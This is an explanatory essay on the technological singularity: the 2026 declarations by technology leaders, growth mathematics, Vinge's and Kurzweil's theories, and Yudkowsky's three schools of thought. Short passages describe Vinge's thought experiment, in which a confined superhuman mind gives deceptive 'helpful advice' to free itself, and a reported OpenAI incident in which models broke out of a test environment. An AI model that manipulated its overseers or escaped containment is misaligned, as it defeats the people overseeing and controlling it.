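# The technological singularity and what it means for collaboration between people and AI

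## What the word means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which an intelligence greater than human intelligence advances technology too fast for people to follow or predict. For decades the term was used mostly in science fiction and futurism. The idea also affects how people think about working with artificial intelligence (AI). Until now, people have done the research behind every new technology, using machines as tools. As long as progress depends on human researchers, their pace limits it. If AI systems can eventually make progress without them, the practical reason for people and AI to work together will disappear, though other reasons may remain.

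In 2026 the leaders of several technology companies said that the singularity had begun or nearly begun, but they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made the claim in early January on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", as LaPresse (2026) reported. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. Musk also said AI was already growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data. By the end of the month he was more guarded. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had started posting messages to one another on a social network called Moltbook, and Musk described this as "just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

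Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, presented the remark alongside Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which describes a gradual transformation in which each new AI ability becomes routine.

The most exact date came from the payments company Stripe (2026), which wrote to its investors on 19 August, at the time of an acquisition, that its leaders had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They admitted that the term was fuzzy, distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts, and explained that they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quoted the founders, Patrick and John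 Collison, as announcing that the world had entered the singularity, but "decided" suggests a working assumption for running a company more than a claim about history. They had held this assumption since at least the spring, when Patrick Collison said in a stage interview, Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, that it was day 120 of the singularity, which works out as 30 April.

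Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the singularity had begun, in a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), published afterwards, defines the singularity as AI systems drastically raising the pace of scientific and technical progress as a whole, so that people find it hard to keep up. He believed that 2026 had provided convincing evidence that this had started.

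Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose a weaker phrase at the close of Google's developer conference in May: "We're at the foothills of the singularity." In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he told Albergotti (2026) that the word meant "the era that we're in". At Stanford the same week, he defined it slightly differently, as the era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general range of human abilities, according to the transcript that McDowell (2026) introduced. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, give or take a year, and regards the present as only the beginning.

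### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value or stops behaving regularly in some other way. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. Physicists use the word in a related way for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity involve something like division by zero and no longer give meaningful results.

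The mathematician Stanisław Ulam applied the word to human history in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These gave the appearance, Ulam wrote, of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. He gave no argument for the idea, and he referred to technology in general, without mentioning thinking machines.

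"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near zero, the function 1/x follows a regular pattern, with its size growing without limit. A function has no such regular pattern near an essential singularity. For example, within any distance of zero, however small, the function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number, comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but Ulam's sentence does not show that von Neumann intended the technical sense. If he did, the image suits an unpredictable future better than a quantity that grows to infinity.

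Three later writers gave the idea most of its present content. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine superior to every person in all intellectual work would also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word in a 1983 magazine article and a 1993 essay, which described the singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes our models of the future useless. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity would arrive in 2045. He based this on a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that advances in technology speed up further advances.

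### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

People who talk about the singularity often also talk about exponentials. Musk does, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted. Mathematically, however, exponential growth has no singularity.

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same. Suppose it starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years. After 100 years it has doubled ten times and reached 1,024, and after 1,000 years it is about 10^30. Its value after t years is N(t) = 2^(t/10), which is finite for every t.

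If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the first again takes 10 years, but the next takes 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The total time is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which adds up to 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. A smooth curve through all these points is N(t) = 20/(20 − t), which has the same shape as 1/x and is likewise undefined when its denominator reaches zero, at t = 20. Mathematicians call such growth hyperbolic.

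| Year | Doubling time constant at 10 years | Each doubling half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 4.0 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |

For the first ten years the two curves would be hard to tell apart. The hyperbolic one starts out slower, at 5% a year against roughly 7%. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate as the quantity grows, but in hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity, from 5% a year at the start to 10% once the quantity has doubled and 20% once it has doubled again. If technology grew this way, better technology would speed up further improvement enough to keep shortening the doubling time.

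The formula gives an infinite value for year 20, so it cannot describe what happens then. The thirtieth doubling would already have to take only about six tenths of a second, and no factory or laboratory works at that speed. For year 21 the formula gives minus 20, which is meaningless if the quantity is, say, the number of computers in the world. The formula assumes that the same feedback operates at every size, and the infinite value shows that this assumption must fail before year 20. Growth will then depend on something the formula leaves out, such as energy, materials, the time that experiments need, or the people who have to approve the next step. Physicists draw the same kind of conclusion about black holes, where the infinity marks the place at which their equations no longer apply.

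Still, the fact that nothing real is infinite is not enough reason to dismiss the singularity. The hyperbolic formula could be wrong only about the last few weeks and right about the two-hundredfold growth before them. The historical sense of the word also depends on how fast things change relative to how fast people adapt, and even exponential growth can be too fast for them. A legislature that takes ten years to write a law will cope badly with a technology that doubles in power every year, even though that technology always remains finite.

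The growth figures in the 2026 declarations describe ordinary compound growth. Stripe reported that its net revenue in the first half of the year was 41% higher than a year earlier. If that rate held, revenue would double about every two years and never reach a singularity. Clark cited a forecast by one of Anthropic's internal models that, under certain conditions, United States output could rise from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That would mean growth of around 10% a year, which would be astonishing for a rich economy.

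### Three senses of the word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grew tired of hearing people use "singularity" for different ideas. His essay "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007) separates three of them and distinguishes a modest core claim from a strong one for each.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean *accelerating change*. The core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, but technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The strong claim is that this change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including human-level AI, will arrive.

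Vinge's sense of the word, which Yudkowsky calls the *event horizon*, is about a limit to prediction. On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. In the strong version, we can know nothing about that future, because we would have to be at least as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would play chess at its level.

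The *intelligence explosion* is the sense of "singularity" that comes from Good and that Yudkowsky himself uses. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away, like a chain reaction in uranium, because each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total, but if each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred.

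Any of these could be true without the others. Human researchers with ever better tools might keep technology accelerating for centuries, even if no mind above the human level ever appeared. Somebody might build such a mind and find that it could not improve itself any further. We would be unable to predict its decisions, but there would be no intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also follow decades of stagnation and fit no smooth curve.

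Yudkowsky points out that the core claims nevertheless support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any such description. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, since minds that run at the speed of transistors would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers. One therefore cannot consistently hold all three ideas in their strong form. A smooth trend that continues on schedule is evidence for Kurzweil's sense of the word, but gives little support to Good's, which requires progress to rise above the trend at some point.

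### What the speakers of 2026 meant

Most of the declarations fall under accelerating change. Stripe's is the clearest case, since it requires only a break in some economic series, not intelligence above the human level. According to figures Kahn obtained from the company, incorporations through Atlas, a Stripe service for setting up companies in Delaware, more than doubled from January on. New sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These figures cover only Stripe's customers, and Stripe concedes that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Kahn also cites a broader analysis of US Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found that one-person firms are up by 20% since 2025, while the founding of larger firms has stayed roughly flat. The institute's explanation is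 that AI agents let a single founder do without employees. If so, AI is changing whom people work with, but that falls short of change too fast to follow.

Yudkowsky rejected a similar usage in 2007. The Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the inflection point at which technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what followed from that definition and found that it came with no argument. Stripe's inflection is an upward turn instead, but his question still applies. One cannot tell from the upturn in some curves on 1 January whether they will keep rising, or why.

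Altman also uses the word to mean accelerating change, but his version is harder to test. If the singularity arrives gradually while daily life looks normal, then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, every new capability can be taken as further evidence of it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that Altman's earlier essay never defines the term, and doubted that anyone knows what it means. He has a point about Altman, though Clark and Hassabis did explain what they meant by it.

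Musk combines two senses of the word. When he describes exponential growth in algorithms, chips and data, he is using the accelerating change sense, and his event horizon is Vinge's image. A black hole's horizon both blocks the view from outside and prevents return. Vinge's sense depends on the blocked view, whereas Musk spoke of the lack of return. Irreversibility appears in none of Yudkowsky's three schools, and many ordinary inventions are irreversible too. Musk's record also gives reason for caution, since Electrek (2026) recalled that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it did not come.

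Clark's lecture draws on all three. He defined the singularity by the speed of science, quoted a passage of Vinge's in which intelligent machines create still more intelligent ones, and called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". He cannot have meant the event horizon in its strong form, in which all our models must be discarded, because he also forecast output in 2030. His evidence was that AI systems now contribute at the frontier of research by proposing solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, helping biologists design viruses and drug candidates, and operating laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These are reasons to expect faster science, but he predicted the speedup itself only for "the coming years". By his own definition, he therefore showed the likely cause of a singularity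 more than the singularity itself.

Hassabis's use of the word is the easiest to test, because he tied it to an event that has not happened yet. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, his description of the "foothills" will have been wrong. He also said the change would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, so he evidently thinks the future is at least roughly predictable.

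None of the five claimed in these statements that an intelligence explosion was complete or that AI systems now build their successors without people. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, but added that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Its definition is the closest of the five to Good's. How much AI already speeds up its own development is an empirical question.

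Some of the disagreement over these declarations comes from another criterion, independence from human control. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Altman made his claim only days later, and Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed it in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escape was only one part of a singularity. He said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, but these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which drew on Reuters, also described the singularity in Clark's lecture as AI development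 outpacing human control, although Clark's definition concerns the pace of science. Jackson and the Collisons do not contradict each other, because new firms can multiply at a record rate in a year in which no AI system chooses its own goals.

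## Vinge's singularity as a limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge first worried about the singularity as a novelist. In a January 1983 *Omni* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He added that anyone who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead already had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

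In a 2001 interview quoted in the same entry, Vinge traced the idea to a 1982 panel discussion. It occurred to him there that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the results would be "in some sense unknowable". He thought his idea differed from von Neumann's because it depended on technology creating something smarter than its makers.

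### From greater intelligence to failed models

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the argument at length for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and surpass people. A large computer network might do so together with its users. People and computers might become so closely connected that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, so if one fails another may succeed. But he also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

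He then argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, using an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Vinge estimated that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through "what if" questions in their heads. A species of hare needs many generations to evolve a white winter coat, but a hunter can work out that white clothing would hide him in snow and put it on the same morning. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace people as people outpaced other animals. It could also work on creating even more intelligent minds, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The analogy has a limit, because a simulation is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, and even a very fast mind has to wait for experiments to supply missing knowledge.

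Any forecast of technology makes assumptions about inventors, such as how many there are, how long they train, and what they find interesting or too hard. So far all inventors have been human, so forecasters could draw on their knowledge of other people. Once something more intelligent than humans drives progress, those assumptions no longer hold, and Vinge concluded that "our models must be discarded".

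Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. By that standard, the surge in new companies that Stripe reported could be part of such a glut.

Vinge also thought that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures somebody else gets it first. He did not expect people to stay in charge afterwards. Good had thought the first ultraintelligent machine might be docile, but Vinge answered that it would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

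### Faster minds and better minds

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are a prisoner in your own house and can communicate only with masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One minute for them is almost two years for you. Vinge thought that within a few years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free, and your masters would have had only a few minutes to see through it.

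Vinge called a mind that is like a human mind but runs faster *weakly superhuman*. A *strongly superhuman* mind would also be better in some way that speed alone could not provide. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), he applied the distinction to uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's brain into a computer. He wrote that uploads running at higher speed would look superhuman from outside but would not become much greater within themselves.

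Forecasters would fail to predict these two kinds of mind for different reasons. A weakly superhuman physicist would write papers that human physicists could follow given enough time, but they would fall hopelessly behind. Only a strongly superhuman mind could produce ideas that people would never understand, and Vinge supports that possibility mainly by analogy with animals. The analogy does not establish that a mind could be as far above people as people are above dogs. Unlike dogs, people have language and writing, which let them pass on abstract ideas, divide a problem among thousands of specialists and record what nobody can hold in mind. Still, nothing rules such a mind out, and even without one, falling 19,000 years behind in a week may be a serious enough problem for anyone who has to make decisions in real time.

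### Amplifying people

Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He wanted them to take the routes through networks and interfaces just as seriously, and called this approach *intelligence amplification* (IA). J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had proposed close partnerships between people and computers three decades earlier, and Vinge thought such partnerships could cause the singularity.

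Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He argued that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what people really are and then building machines to match. He cited as precedents the speculation that life began as an addition to more primitive, crystal-based life, and Lynn Margulis's view that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He also thought IA was already under way, writing in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

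Most of Vinge's proposals needed only an ordinary computer science department. One was to involve people in solving problems that researchers normally left to machines. His example was hill-climbing, a search method that repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result. The method easily gets stuck on a low hill when a higher one is nearby. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search, even in problems with too many variables for anyone to picture the landscape directly.

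Vinge hoped that artists would combine their aesthetic sense with the machine's ability to generate images, whereas earlier computer aids had mostly saved labour. He also suggested admitting teams of people and computers to some chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but few people had asked how a human player might use that strength to achieve something even better. He expected such tournaments to encourage research in intelligence amplification (IA), just as allowing computers to compete had encouraged research in AI.

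In 1993, Vinge thought that decision support systems, programs that help managers and other professionals choose between options, were in danger of becoming oracles. He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informs the user. His criticism applies well beyond the software of that time. He also wanted interfaces that didn't require people to sit in front of a computer.

Vinge also made proposals for groups. A local network could help a team achieve more than its members could separately, for instance by keeping a meeting on its subject or separating members' expertise from their egos. He compared the task to writing rules of order for a combined organism of people and machines. He limited the idea to working teams because in politics such automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. The internet was the largest example and the one progressing fastest.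 He thought the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Direct links between brains and computers were part of a more distant programme that also drew on biology.

By 1998, Vinge was no longer confident that IA was easier. He agreed that it might be slow to develop, and when he ranked the possible outcomes for fun, he put it behind both a sudden takeoff in networks of many small devices and no singularity at all. The AI systems that prompted the declarations of 2026 also weaken his original argument. Their developers trained them on enormous amounts of human writing without first finding out what people really are, a shortcut he had not considered. He was right, though, that AI and IA would advance each other, since many people now use those same systems to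 extend their own work.

Vinge had hoped that IA would also be safer, because people would take part in the change themselves. In 1993 he concluded only that it might give them more options. He made a stronger case in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. IA might not slow events down, but it could help researchers keep up with them, and the internet could involve very large numbers of thoughtful people. Both would give people more opportunity for deliberate control.

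Intelligence amplification (IA) was dangerous because of the people it would amplify. One of Vinge's reviewers pointed out that IA for individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made humans treat competition as deadly, whereas a machine built from scratch might be more benign. In 2005 Vinge credited a version of this worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

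Vinge took the objection seriously and offered two remedies. He argued that since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, governments and others should strongly encourage public research, and that as many people as possible should benefit from it. He thought humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. Wide access would make a small elite less likely, but it would do less to limit aggression, because a thousand amplified rivals may be no safer than one. Machines might not be safer than amplified people either, since a mind without evolved aggression could still do great harm in pursuit of some other aim.

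### How much people could still foresee

Vinge stated the limit to prediction most strongly in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to 1995, where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Taken literally, this contradicts much of what he wrote. In the same interview he suggested that the singularity may explain why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, an explanation that requires some idea of what civilisations are like afterwards. His 1993 essay describes minds that communicate far faster than speech and copy and merge parts of themselves. In it he also urges people to set good initial conditions, advice that would be pointless if nobody could foresee any of the consequences.

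The economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on this in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), for which he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence appeared plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked to speculate about what came next, though usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Commenting on the contributions, he also pointed out that his scenarios did not agree with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios. That removes the contradiction, because he was not claiming to know which of these incompatible futures would happen.

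Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. But Hanson soon complained that little was left of the claim, since Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (quoted in Lorrey, 1998, *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*).

The weaker claim is more informative than that, because it implies which forecasts would fail. Forecasts that rely on how human researchers think and work would fail first, but physical limits would still apply. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it, and no intelligence can send a signal faster than light. Vinge's black hole metaphor allows for this kind of partial knowledge, since astronomers can measure a black hole's mass without seeing inside it and use that mass to calculate how stars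 move around it.

A spectator who cannot foresee a single move by Deep Blue can still predict that it will beat an amateur, because everyone knows it was built to win. People might not know a superhuman mind's aims, and then even the broad outcome of its actions would be hard to predict. How much people can predict therefore depends largely on whether its makers succeed in giving it aims that they understand.

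The limit also depends on who is predicting. Michael Lorrey argued, in a message quoted by den Otter (1998), that the singularity is a horizon people will never reach, because their intelligence grows as they approach it, and with it their ability to imagine what lies ahead. This may hold for a gradual transition through IA, but only for people whose intelligence is amplified. Orban asked Vinge in 2008 how his fiction fitted with the event horizon (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*). Vinge replied that he believed in the horizon more strongly than most people, and that a goldfish could not understand their interview, but he qualified this for a transition that takes years.

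### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2005, and as of October 2026 a little over four years of that period remain. Hassabis's date for AGI falls at the end of the period, and AGI need not exceed human ability. AI systems already surpass people at many tasks, but people still direct the research, so greater-than-human intelligence does not yet drive progress in Vinge's sense. He also predicted that the notion of a singularity would become commonplace before the event. It has, at least among technology executives, but the notion could have spread even if no singularity is coming.

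Vinge made a bolder forecast in the essay's abstract, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The thirty years ended in March 2023. Whether the means existed by then is debatable, but the human era has not ended.

Vinge based his window largely on hardware, and he reported that expert opinion on it varied widely. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted an estimate that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes about ten doublings, until 2012, while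 closing a gap of ten billion takes about 33, until 2058. An error about neurons could therefore move the date by more than four decades. Vinge also expected the software to take longer than the hardware.

He also described how people would notice that the singularity was not coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, although progress would have ended.

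In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave a possible reason in the form of a joke law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware adds one unit of software effectiveness, a millionfold improvement adds only two. Software would then improve only by equal steps even while hardware improved exponentially. Vinge named three symptoms: large software projects would fail, demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, and software would be too weak to support radical research on new hardware. The growth in code output that Clark reported at Anthropic is only weak evidence against this, because more code is not necessarily better code.

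Vinge never treated the singularity as certain. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he presented it as the most likely of the scenarios that were not disasters. Two years later he gave a talk on futures without it. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What if the singularity does not happen*, one of these futures ended in nuclear war and gradual extinction, while in another the population settled at around three billion and education brought a long peace.

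His tests are less useful for anticipating a hard takeoff, which he thought might come without obvious precursors. A year without warning signs would then be no evidence that it was far away. Only its failure to happen over a long period could count against it. In the *Wired* interview, he said that within fifty years, or by 2045 counting from 1995, the singularity would either have happened or people would probably know in detail why it could not.

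## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about how much people can foresee. He accepts that nobody with an unenhanced brain could keep up after the singularity, but he thinks we can already say a good deal about it because technology improves along regular curves. In *The Singularity*, a 2001 talk, he traced this confidence to his work as an inventor. He said that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time, so he tracked how fast computers and communications were improving and used the trends to time his own projects. He then extended the same curves over the rest of the century.

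In his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil wrote that time speeds up as order increases, meaning that important events come at ever shorter intervals. He even claimed that the law predicts the emergence of technology on Earth, in a passage reproduced in *Law of Accelerating Returns*, an online collection of excerpts. Kurzweil (2001) stated the law more fully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that an evolutionary process uses the methods it developed at one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. Its "returns", such as speed or value for money, also rise exponentially. In his account, biological evolution is one such process, and technology continues it.

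*Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) defines "order" as how well information fits a purpose. For Kurzweil, information has to mean something in a process, so random noise carries none. A recording of radiation levels from space is information, but doubling its length adds data without adding order. A theory that unites separate ideas in a simpler form may increase order.

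Kurzweil's historical evidence is that major advances have taken less and less time. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. The printing press took about a century to spread, and the World Wide Web took only a few years.

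### How progress feeds on itself

The main mechanism is that better tools speed up the making of the next ones. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers. *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (Kurzweil and Meyer, 2003) reports that a designer could by then specify a few high-level parameters and leave twelve layers of design to software. People still guided the work, but Kurzweil expected the acceleration to continue "when the technology itself takes full control of its own progression".

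When computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it, and investors put more money into improving it. Kurzweil treats this as a second feedback loop that increases the rate of growth itself.

Any particular technology eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil describes its progress as an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then leveling off. As progress levels off, research money moves to possible successors, one of which usually already works in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then transistors were already used in portable radios, and they went on to replace vacuum tubes in computers as well. A chain of such S-curves can look like one continuous exponential curve.

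Kurzweil found five successive S-curves in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the calculators of the 1890 US census, and found that it kept growing through every change of hardware. In his account, Moore's law describes only the fifth S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor parts would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips.

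Kurzweil addresses the objection that every exponential trend eventually exhausts some resource, as rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food. He argues that technology draws on human ingenuity and its own growing stock of tools. He concedes that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

Kurzweil's argument depends on each successor technology arriving on time and having as much room for improvement as the one it replaces. If a successor comes ten years late, everything after it is delayed by ten years. Computing has gone through four such changes, which is a short record for inferring a law. Other technologies have done worse; airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

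It is also hard to say where one technology ends and the next begins. Today's AI chips are still integrated circuits, and they have kept improving since 2019. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. This improvement can be called a late stage of the fifth S-curve, but the online essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* treats graphics processors as a separate paradigm. Because the boundaries are so flexible, a supporter of the law can explain any slowdown as a pause before the next curve.

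### The mathematics

Kurzweil's simplest model has two quantities. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He makes two assumptions:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

The letters a and b stand for constants. In the first equation, doubling knowledge doubles the computing power that the same money buys. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer becomes four times as fast. In the second equation, the rate at which knowledge grows, dW/dt, is proportional to computing power, so computers twice as powerful help produce new knowledge twice as fast.

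Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows in proportion to the amount that already exists, as money does at compound interest, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(abt)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth. If ab is 0.69 per year, knowledge doubles every year, and so does computing power.

Kurzweil's 49 machines did not fit this curve, however. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. To explain the shortening, he added the resources that people spend on computation, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially as well. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out this version:

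N = N₀e^(ct)

dW/dt = bNV

New knowledge now depends on how much computing each dollar buys, multiplied by the number of dollars. Substituting for N and V, and writing k for abN₀, gives dW/dt = ke^(ct)W. Knowledge still grows in proportion to itself, but the percentage rate, ke^(ct), rises exponentially. The solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

Mathematicians call this double exponential growth. The solution printed in the 2001 essay grows more slowly, because its exponent rises only with the square of time. That solution does not follow from the essay's assumptions.

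Suppose computing power initially doubles in one year and spending doubles every ten years. The doubling time for computing power falls to six months after ten years, three months after twenty, and less than nine hours after a century. The formula still gives a finite value for every date, because the doubling time halves only once a decade and never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time halves each time the quantity doubles.

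Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean change so fast that it looks like a break in history to people as they are now. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) applies the mathematical sense of the word to his rate of progress, but that sense doesn't fit, since he wrote that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

The roboticist Hans Moravec showed how much the predicted growth depends on the assumptions. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that each equal addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computing power, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W in suitable units. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate without help from computers, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the work and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W and V = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as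 t approaches 1.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) reduces the question of whether growth becomes infinite in finite time to a single exponent. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^p, it becomes infinite at t = 1 when p is 2, at t = 10 when p is 1.1, and at t = 100 when p is 1.01. It grows exponentially only when p is exactly 1, and more slowly when p is lower. Kurzweil's basic model has p = 1 because he made both equations strictly proportional. Nobody has measured the feedback precisely enough to distinguish a p of 1 from 1.01 or 0.9.

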